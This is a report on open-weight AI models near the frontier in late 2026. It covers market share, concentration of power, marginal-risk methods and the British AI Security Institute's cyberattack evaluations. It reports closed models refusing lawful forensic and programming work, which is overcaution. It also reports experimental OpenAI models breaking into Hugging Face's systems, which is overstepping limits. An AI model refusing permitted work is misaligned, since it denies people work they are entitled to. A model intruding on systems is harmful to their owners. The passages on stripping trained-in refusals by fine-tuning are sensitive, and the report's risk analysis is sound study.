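# Open-Weight AI Models Near the Frontier: The Case For and Against Release, and Whether Personal Agents Require It

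## What open-weight models are and who releases them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or trillions of them. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and further rounds teach it to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with these files and a large enough computer can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

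Users can reach a closed model only through a website, app, or application programming interface (API) run by its developer or a partner. An API lets other software send requests to the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. These models make up the frontier, the most capable models available to the public at a given time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight models about three months behind the frontier in early December 2026.

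The dispute over release mostly concerns frontier-adjacent models, those within roughly a year of the frontier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) limits its proposals to an even narrower group, models that approach or match the frontier in risky domains, to avoid burdening everyone else who publishes weights. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models.

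### What publishing the weights allows

A person who runs a model on their own machine keeps their questions, files and answers there. Tse and colleagues count running models locally among the benefits of release, for sensitive data that must stay on particular premises and for places without reliable internet. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to fit on the handset. The largest models need specialised hardware, so most people who use them rent it or go through a hosting company.

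Anyone with the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples, to alter its behaviour or add a skill. It costs far less than the original training. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) puts the practical minimum for a light form of fine-tuning on a 30-billion-parameter Meta model at one data-centre processor. Hugging Face runs the main site for downloading open models and sells hosting for them. Developers use fine-tuning to adapt models to languages with few speakers or to specialised professional work, but it can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

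Copying an open-weight model costs almost nothing, and a downloaded copy stays unchanged for as long as somebody keeps the files. The provider of a closed model can alter or retire it, and everyone who built on it then has to adjust.

Many people call open-weight models "open source". Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, calls the term imprecise shorthand because developers don't usually publish the training data or code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for releases that include both, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data. Full openness is rare among prominent models. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included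 the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Four forms of access

How much a user gains from published weights depends on how that user reaches the model.

| Form of access | Who sees the user's data | Who can change the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The developer, or the partner that runs the service | The developer | The developer |
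| Hosted open model | The hosting company | The host, for its own customers; anyone else, in their own copy | The host can stop offering it, but other hosts and copies remain |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the machine | Whoever has a copy | Nobody |
| Fully open source, run on the user's machine | Whoever runs the machine | Whoever has a copy, who can also change the data and code and train it again | Nobody |

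A hosted open model is an open-weight model that runs on a company's servers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) listed seven companies through which customers could use the model at release, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq. A hosted open model gives less privacy than its name may suggest, because privacy depends on whose machine runs the model. A customer of Together AI sends prompts to Together AI, much as a ChatGPT user sends them to OpenAI. The customer's advantage is being able to switch to another company that offers the same model or download the weights.

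Full openness is useful for studying and reproducing a model because, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders cannot repeat the training from beginning to end with the weights alone. It adds no privacy beyond what downloaded weights already give.

### The controls a publisher gives up

The provider of a closed model can decide who gets an account, read or automatically screen users' requests, and cut users off. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Downloaded models have no such screening, and their developers cannot revoke access.

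Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Publishing a model's weights affects them differently depending on whether they are outside the model or trained into it. Filters that a provider runs around the model stay on the provider's servers. A developer can publish filtering software along with the weights, but users can leave it switched off. Refusals trained into the weights are included in the release, which is why Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training beforehand, but users can remove them by fine-tuning the model.

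Dangerous flaws are also harder to correct in an open-weight model. The provider of a closed model can fix the copy on its servers, and every user gets the fix at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people switch to it. Tse and colleagues add that the publisher will often not learn of abuse, because it cannot watch how people use the model or trace harm back to a user. They say closed providers also have a narrow view of what customers do with a model.

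Hosting companies keep some of these powers. They can screen requests and suspend customers, though a suspended customer can try a less careful host or download the weights.

A developer that publishes a model's weights entirely loses the ability to withdraw them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). During those twelve days, Moonshot could still have restricted the model, changed it or cancelled the release of the weights. Once the files were public, it could delete its own download page but not the copies on other people's disks. A licence can forbid certain uses, and several of the models below have restrictive licences, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

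People who disagree about much else in this debate agree that releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for holding back any model that its developer cannot release safely, calls the resulting access permanent. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the American government to pay for more releases but accepts that a downloaded model has no "kill switch". Z.ai, which releases open-weight models itself, says in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back.

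### Agents, distillation and quantization

An agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out tasks in many steps. The program that connects them, often called a harness, gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model requests a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. In a small example from Hugging Face using Meta's Muse Glimmer, a user supplies a photograph of a city and asks what clothes to pack, and the model has to recognise the city and call a weather service. An agent with access to files or permission to run code can do much more.

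A personal agent acts for one person, using that person's accounts, files and history. Its personal context is the private information it reads and remembers, such as messages, calendar entries, health records and bank statements.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its larger Muse model. A company can also distill another company's model, and Hedlin proposes that American developers of closed models sell the right to distill those models to American developers of open ones.

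Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, so a model needs less memory but usually loses some quality. According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, which is still far more memory than a home computer has.

Hugging Face's demonstrations for Muse Glimmer, whose weights are public, include both hosted and local use. One connects OpenClaw, an agent program, to a copy of the model on a server rented from Hugging Face, so the user's data leaves the user's machine. In another, the model searches for a quantized version of itself, downloads it and starts it on the user's own computer, so the data stays there.

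### The main models of late 2026

Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, Raschka compared models on a common index and ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, ranked highest among the American models, about three months behind Kimi. Meta had presented Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model in October, but by Raschka's figures it held that position for less than seven weeks.

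Release dates can differ by a few weeks between lists. Lambert's timeline places GLM-5.3 in August, while Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, gives 4 September. Europe's main entry is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. On 29 October, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported its release. The date for the small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba comes from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

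Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each piece of text they process, a design called mixture of experts. Such a model needs enough memory to hold all its weights, but its speed depends mostly on the number of active weights.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Total weights (active) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026 | about 2.8 trillion | Lambert; 问舟 |
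| Muse Glimmer | Meta, US | 10 August 2026 | 30 billion | Hugging Face |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba, China | August 2026 | 27 billion | 凤凰网 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | August or early September 2026 | – | Lambert; Interconnects |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek, China | by late September 2026 | – | Hedlin |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion (42 billion) | Meta |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 29 October 2026 | 1 trillion | Stanciuc |
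| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Raschka; 问舟 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | Raschka |

Kimi K3's size is inferred from its successor, which Moonshot built on it. Another very large Chinese model may soon join the list. Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) reported on 4 December that the developer MiniMax had announced an open-weight model with 2.74 trillion weights, 66 billion of them active.

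Chinese models also lead in use, at least where outsiders can count it. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight and that Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), summarising a Hugging Face report, says that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that Americans published in the first seven months of the year were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, quantized or converted for particular chips. Models of that size account for only 1% of all downloads from Hugging Face, and models below one billion parameters for 83%. But downloads understate how widely the large models are used, since a hosting company can serve many customers from one download.

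Companies have commercial reasons to give weights away. After unveiling Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot ran so short of computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers within three days. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) points out that publishing the weights could spread the model well beyond the computers Moonshot controls. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, and the models they publish demonstrate what those chips can do. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use. Anthropic and OpenAI, which warn most loudly about open weights, also have a commercial stake, because they sell access to closed models that compete with cheap open ones.

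Developers can never take back a model's weights once they have published them. Whether they should release models this close to the frontier depends largely on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, and on how that harm compares with the benefits of wide access. A narrower question is whether personal agents require such releases. According to an argument that became prominent in August 2026, the month of Muse Glimmer's release, an agent with deep access to someone's private life should run on a model that the person can keep a copy of. If that is right, personal agents are a special reason to release capable models, unless a closed or hosted model can protect the same information well enough.

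## How open release spreads capability and power

Supporters of open release argue that publishing a model's weights lets many other parties run and adapt it. Companies that host the same model compete on price, so prices fall and customers depend less on any one provider. They conclude that open release gives more people control over a powerful technology. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, calls for the United States to pursue wider access, more competition and greater control for Americans over the technology they rely on. Microsoft (2026), which published the letter on its website, sells cloud services on which customers run open-weight models.

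There is good evidence that published models spread quickly and that, by late 2026, they had helped to bring prices down sharply. The evidence that they spread power is weaker, because few organisations own the computing power needed to train and run large models.

### The balance-of-power argument

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg made the political case for putting capable AI agents in everyone's hands. He expects people to be using superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability, within a few years. Because people disagree about what a good life is, he argues, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone, however well it was designed. Democracies deal with conflicting interests by letting people and institutions check one another. Zuckerberg wants people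 with their own agents to check one another in the same way, so that no small group can dominate the rest.

Zuckerberg illustrates this with a thought experiment about a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation. He likewise argues that a business that alone had superintelligence would outcompete all others, while universal access would make markets livelier. He applies the same reasoning to computer security and to keeping control of AI.

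The lawyer example assumes that two litigants with the same model are equal, but they would also need the same computing power. A large company could have thousands of copies testing arguments for weeks, while its opponent has one copy for an afternoon. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg himself expects police and armed forces to stay ahead of criminals because more computing power will give them "significantly more intelligence from the same models". Meta also plans to offer a free version and auction extra computing power to paying users. Rich litigants would therefore still have better lawyers, though the gap could be narrower than it is now, since many poor litigants have no lawyer at all.

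The argument is also about wide access, which does not always require published weights. Most of the essay describes agents that Meta would provide to billions of people, and a closed service could also give everyone legal help. Published weights matter because the provider of a closed service can change it, withdraw it or decide whom to serve. If billions of people depended on one company's agent, that company would hold the kind of power Zuckerberg wants to spread. He calls open source a force against centralisation, but promises only that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon".

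Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), agrees with Zuckerberg about decentralisation but distrusts him. He holds Zuckerberg more responsible than anyone for turning an open social web into a closed one, and notes that Zuckerberg became concerned about concentrated power just as Meta was losing the AI race. This is a reason to doubt that Meta would keep publishing its models if it took the lead, though it doesn't refute the argument for decentralisation.

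Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had raised the worry about concentrated power three years earlier, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). If outside developers can build on a model freely, less of the wealth from AI goes to a handful of technology companies. The worry is also political, because the major labs are unelected and mainly serve themselves and their shareholders, yet their products may transform much of public life. Seger and colleagues also consider other ways to spread this wealth and power. Publishing a model lets people use and change it, but gives them no say in what its developer trains next.

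In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which had just reversed a contested decision. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it, and writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". But a developer that publishes weights also decides alone, and cannot reverse the decision.

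### Who runs and adapts published models

Many people use published models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Over that period, Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much of their share of downloads, while unaffiliated developers and Chinese companies gained share. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the number of companies running models on its marketplace rose from 78 to 131 in the year to November 2026.

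Some of the adapted models serve people whom large developers neglect. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. *Beyond the Binary* cites figures from the code-sharing site GitHub showing nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost double the number in 2023, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The connection to open models is indirect, however, and few studies have measured how the most advanced ones affect an economy.

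Large companies benefit too. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-facing AI features, according to *2025*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' yearly report on business use of AI (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* reports that open models handle about a quarter of AI use at AT&T, which expects the share to reach 80%. Free models save money for large companies as well as their smaller rivals, so they do not by themselves narrow the gap between them.

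Putting an open model into a finished product is harder than downloading it. In a 2026 survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers most often named computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) as obstacles. Only 17% said the models performed too poorly.

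People who run a model at home don't need a hosting company, but they still depend on others. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines llama.cpp, a free program that runs open models on ordinary computers and underlies popular tools such as Ollama and LM Studio. Lee and colleagues classified 7,681 accepted changes to the program from March 2023 to March 2026 by the part affected and the contributor's employer. Individual volunteers made about 65% of the changes in the early months and about 30% by 2026. About 800 changes were to code for Nvidia chips, nearly twice as many as for Apple's. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face. Lee and colleagues conclude that local use lets more people take part, while control moves to chip makers, model distributors and core maintainers. Because the program is open source, dissatisfied users could continue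 a separate version, but they would need people to maintain it.

Most users reach language models through cloud services. Using a hosted open model still keeps them from depending on a single seller, but it does little to change who owns the data centres. For this reason, *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters*, an earlier paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library, found that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI.

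### Prices and market share

To show how concentrated the market is, supporters of release often cite an estimate that three providers account for roughly 88% of API use among American enterprises. Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, a company that builds open models, cites it in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). The estimate comes from a report by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. For that report, Tully and colleagues drew on a survey of 495 American decision-makers, conducted between 7 and 25 November 2025, that asked what share of their AI work each model handled. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each application, compared them with public financial figures and estimated shares of 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google.

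These are estimated shares of spending, although both Menlo and Kostanyan describe them as usage. Spending understates how much cheap models are used, especially open models that companies run on their own machines without paying API fees. The number was also nine months old when Kostanyan used it.

A second survey supports the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not their ranking. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed the chief information officers of 100 of the world's largest companies and described "an emerging oligopoly". According to The Decoder's report on the survey, OpenAI took about 56% of spending, twice its share in Menlo's estimate. For 2026 the respondents expected 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google, again nearly nine-tenths in total. More than a third of the companies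 preferred closed models, citing faster improvement, data security and a shortage of AI staff.

Platforms that route requests to AI models can measure use directly in tokens, the words or parts of words that models process and providers charge for. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combined records from one such platform, OpenRouter, with benchmark scores. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of tokens and took over 95% of revenue, though they cost on average six times as much as open ones. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and usually caught up within 13 weeks.

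Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that cost more and scored worse on benchmarks than some open model, and calculated what their users would save by switching. Average prices would have fallen by over 70%. They estimated that the saving across the whole market would have been $24.8 billion in 2025, with a range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, but most customers did not take it. The estimate is a large extrapolation, since OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and the main figure is based on Menlo's estimate of the market's size. Eastwood notes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that it also ignores the cost of switching. Nagle is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

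Open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the company's own data. Price alone doesn't seem to explain the change. In *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens on the same platform, a model that cost 10% less had only about 0.5–0.7% more use. The study compared different models, so it can't show how customers respond when one model gets cheaper. OpenRouter attributes the shift to open models becoming good enough to run agents, which use so many tokens that small price differences add up.

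The average price of a million tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 in late November. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), OpenRouter attributes 28% of that fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to caching, in which a provider reuses text it has already processed. Competition from open models may also have pushed closed providers to cut their prices, an effect not counted in the 28%.

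Vercel, whose AI Gateway offers a similar service, saw the same pattern. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models rose from 13% of the gateway's tokens in April to 56% in August. They accounted for only 14% of spending in August, while Anthropic alone accounted for 64%.

| Source | Market and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
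|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | about 20% | under 5% |
| Tully and colleagues | US enterprises, November 2025 | – | 11% |
| Kitson | Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter | OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | just over a quarter |

Token counts somewhat overstate the use of open models. An agent resends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at every step, so agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but only 21% of requests. Both platforms also attract developers who like to switch between models, and neither records use through ChatGPT subscriptions or of models that people run at home.

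The spending figures matter more for the argument about power, because revenue helps pay for the next generation of models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that open models offered the best performance for the money at low and middle prices, while closed models led at high prices. Customers seem to send bulk work to cheap open models and keep paying closed providers for the hardest tasks.

Use of open models is concentrated too. Seven Chinese developers account for 83% of the tokens that open-weight models process on OpenRouter. In the week ending 7 December 2026, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 62% of the tokens that went to the ten most used models, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

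A leading developer of open models has less power over its customers, though, because any other host with a copy of the weights can undercut it. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first such rise for an open model. Other hosts can charge less for the same model, whereas only Anthropic and its partners can sell access to Claude. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson fears the loss of that competition. Alderson would pay ten times today's prices without hesitation, and expects that a few closed providers with no open rivals would charge accordingly.

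### Lawful work that closed providers block

Depending on a closed provider can disrupt users' work as well as cost them money. Closed providers filter requests to stop hackers, and in 2026 programmers complained that the filters also blocked ordinary work. *Personal digital sovereignty* (Rašić, 2026) collects examples. Since June, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has switched users from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8 whenever an automatic classifier flags a message as related to cybersecurity. One developer triggered the switch while fixing a bug in their own password manager. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, complained in late October of "many security stops" during work unrelated to security.

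The programmer Armin Ronacher asked an agent to download and compile the programming language PHP, and the provider blocked the request as "violative cyber content". Rašić suspects that a recently disclosed flaw in PHP prompted the block. Earlier in October, Ronacher had run into a filter while trying to set up a Windows computer without a Microsoft account. An AI researcher was flagged for training a competitor to Claude, although the training data came from an open-source model and Claude had only submitted jobs and analysed results.

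In the most serious case, experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and Hugging Face's responders asked leading closed models to analyse the attack logs. The closed models refused because their safeguards treated the forensic work as hacking, according to Kostanyan, so the responders used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

These cases show that over-blocking happens, but not how often. Most come from posts by individual programmers, and nobody in Rašić's collection reports how many lawful requests passed or how many attacks the filters stopped. Better filters or customer identity checks could also reduce over-blocking without anyone releasing weights. Rašić would still object, because the provider would keep deciding what customers may do with a tool they pay for. If one host of an open-weight model blocks a user, that user can try another host or run the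 model independently. Rašić concedes that most people have neither the hardware nor the interest to run a large model themselves.

### Activists under authoritarian governments

A closed model's provider may endanger dissidents as well as limit their access, argues Alex Gladstein in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists in using AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can read what users type, governments can demand the records, and spies or rogue employees can steal them. Closed services also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian rule don't have, while a downloaded model requires no account or card.

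Gladstein writes that in the past year the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia, Roya Mahboob from Afghanistan and Leopoldo López from Venezuela. Activists have used agents to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents, online museums for political prisoners, and ways to communicate when a government shuts down the internet. Gladstein runs the training and reports first-hand observations, without comparing these activists to others who used closed services or no AI. The observations show that agents are useful to activists, but not that the agents must run on open weights.

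Gladstein admits that local AI is at an early stage. Models small enough for a phone aren't powerful enough for the agents activists need, and running a larger model on a rented server again involves a company that a government can make demands of. A government that filters the internet can also block the website that hosts a model, contrary to his claim that nobody can stop a person from downloading one, though copies could still travel on a memory stick.

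The governments these activists oppose can download the same models. Gladstein points out that authoritarian states, China above all, already use AI for surveillance and censorship. An open release may therefore add more to the abilities of a small group of activists than to those of a powerful state. This applies best to writing, programming and research. For surveillance, a state's advantage comes from its data and computing power, and a cheap, capable model makes both more useful.

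### Countries without a frontier developer

Governments have a similar interest in not depending on foreign companies. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for its national language model. The Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report on open source describes sovereignty as "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". Google trained Gemma, but Ukraine can adapt it, run it on Ukrainian machines and keep it if Google changes its policy. Switzerland went further. According to Mozilla, a public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

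Few countries can train a model near the frontier, so for most, sovereignty means adapting a model built elsewhere, often by a Chinese company. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopts Chinese models uncritically, it "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Kostanyan, whose employer offers an alternative to Chinese models, raises the possibility that they have censorship built in.

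A foreign government can order a company to cut off a closed service overnight, but it cannot switch off a model that another country already holds. That country still depends on others for the next model and the chips to run it. Europe hosts only 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, by CFG's figures, against roughly 75% in the United States. A European ministry that holds a large model's weights may therefore still have to rent American machines to run it for millions of citizens.

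### Who pays for the next model

All of this depends on someone continuing to train strong models and give them away, and that can change quickly. Llama was the open-weight model that American enterprises used most in 2025, but Meta published no major new version after that April. Tully and colleagues cite this as one reason open models' share of the enterprise market fell from 19% to 11%. Enterprises didn't simply switch to Chinese models, which had about 1% of the market.

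Nvidia has become an important American sponsor of open models. It publishes its own and, according to Gladstein, has acquired Hugging Face. That puts the main site for downloading open models, and the core developers of llama.cpp, under the company whose chips account for the largest share of that program's hardware work. The open-weight movement was meant to reduce dependence on a few companies, but it had come to depend heavily on Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. When he resigned in 2026, people in the industry feared that American support for open weights would dwindle, and his return calmed them.

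Public funding, as in Switzerland, could make the supply of open-weight models steadier, and Lee and colleagues want governments to also fund the software that runs them. If releases stopped, a company or ministry with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro could still use it in 2030, but would have to go to closed providers for anything better.

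## How to measure the risk a release adds

A criminal can use an open-weight model to write fraudulent emails, but could also write them by hand or with a closed model, so only the harm the open model adds counts as marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing this risk by comparing deliberate misuse of open models with what people could do using closed models or older technologies such as web search. Most of its authors were academics, but several worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) credits the same two comparisons to a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others.

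### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling in computer security.

1. Name the threat. The analyst specifies the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that would be and what resources they have.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people already face without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
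4. Give evidence of added risk. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little. One that produces more illegal material than the police can handle adds a lot.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new defences built on the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two threats and reached opposite results. The first was fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make these with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Open image models still made the problem considerably worse, because people without any expertise could now make pictures of a specific person on a laptop or phone. Defending against this looked hard because nobody could recall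 the models.

The second threat was automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same ones, and in February 2024 the authors knew of no criminal who had succeeded with an open model. They judged the added risk to be low. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. A finding like this can go out of date quickly. *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's collection of its work on the subject, includes an October 2026 report in which staff used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

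Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had added risk, but did not call them wrong. The incomplete studies don't show that the added risk was low either.

The method covers only known threats and offers no way to weigh a release's risks against its benefits, as its authors acknowledge. They also set aside scenarios in which an AI system itself takes control.

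### The steps as a formula

Kapoor and colleagues describe their steps in words. A simple formula makes it easier to see which quantity people are disagreeing about:

ΔH = N × Δp × h − D

- ΔH is the harm that a release adds over some period, such as a year.
- N is the number of attackers who try to cause the harm in that period.
- Δp is the rise in an attacker's chance of success. It equals p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the chance with the released model and p₀ is the chance without it.
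- h is the average harm of one successful attack, in money, lives or some other unit.
- D is the harm that defenders prevent with the same model and could not have prevented without it, in the same unit as h.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 criminals each attempt one attack a year, that a release raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, and that each success costs the victim $100,000. The attacks then do $2 million more damage a year (1,000 × 0.02 × $100,000). If defenders use the model to prevent $1.5 million of damage in the same year, the release adds a net $500,000 of harm.

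The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the criminals could already trick a closed model into helping them, their chance without the release might be 2.5% rather than 1%, and the extra damage falls to $500,000. But defenders could have used closed models as well, so D is smaller too. If the open model lets them prevent only $300,000 more than a closed one would, the release adds $200,000 in damage overall. Comparing attackers who have a closed model with defenders who have nothing would make the release look better than it is.

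A release can also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Their chance of success without the model was zero, so their entire chance of success with it counts as an increase. In the first version of the example, 500 newcomers with a 3% chance would add another $1.5 million of damage.

For the worst threats, N is small and h is enormous. If five groups each want to start a pandemic that would kill a million people, raising each group's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point adds 5,000 expected deaths. Experiments probably can't measure an increase that small reliably, so estimates for such threats rest mostly on judgement.

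People also disagree about D. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both can be right about different defenders. A large software company can scan all its code with a new model and send the fixes to every customer, while a hospital has to install those fixes on old equipment that it can't easily switch off.

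### How far behind open models are

If closed models gain a dangerous ability months before open ones do, defenders such as the hospital can use those months to prepare for attackers whose models have no safeguards. The length of the lag therefore affects both p₁, since better-prepared targets are harder to attack, and the harm each successful attack does.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a detailed measurement for cyberattacks. It puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

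AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI rated 18 tasks as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

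In the second kind of test, a model had to attack a simulated network from beginning to end without help. One of the networks, a corporate network of about 20 machines, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this longer lag as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also have no staff or software defending them, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company.

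AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. They were also much cheaper to run. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though each may be less likely to work.

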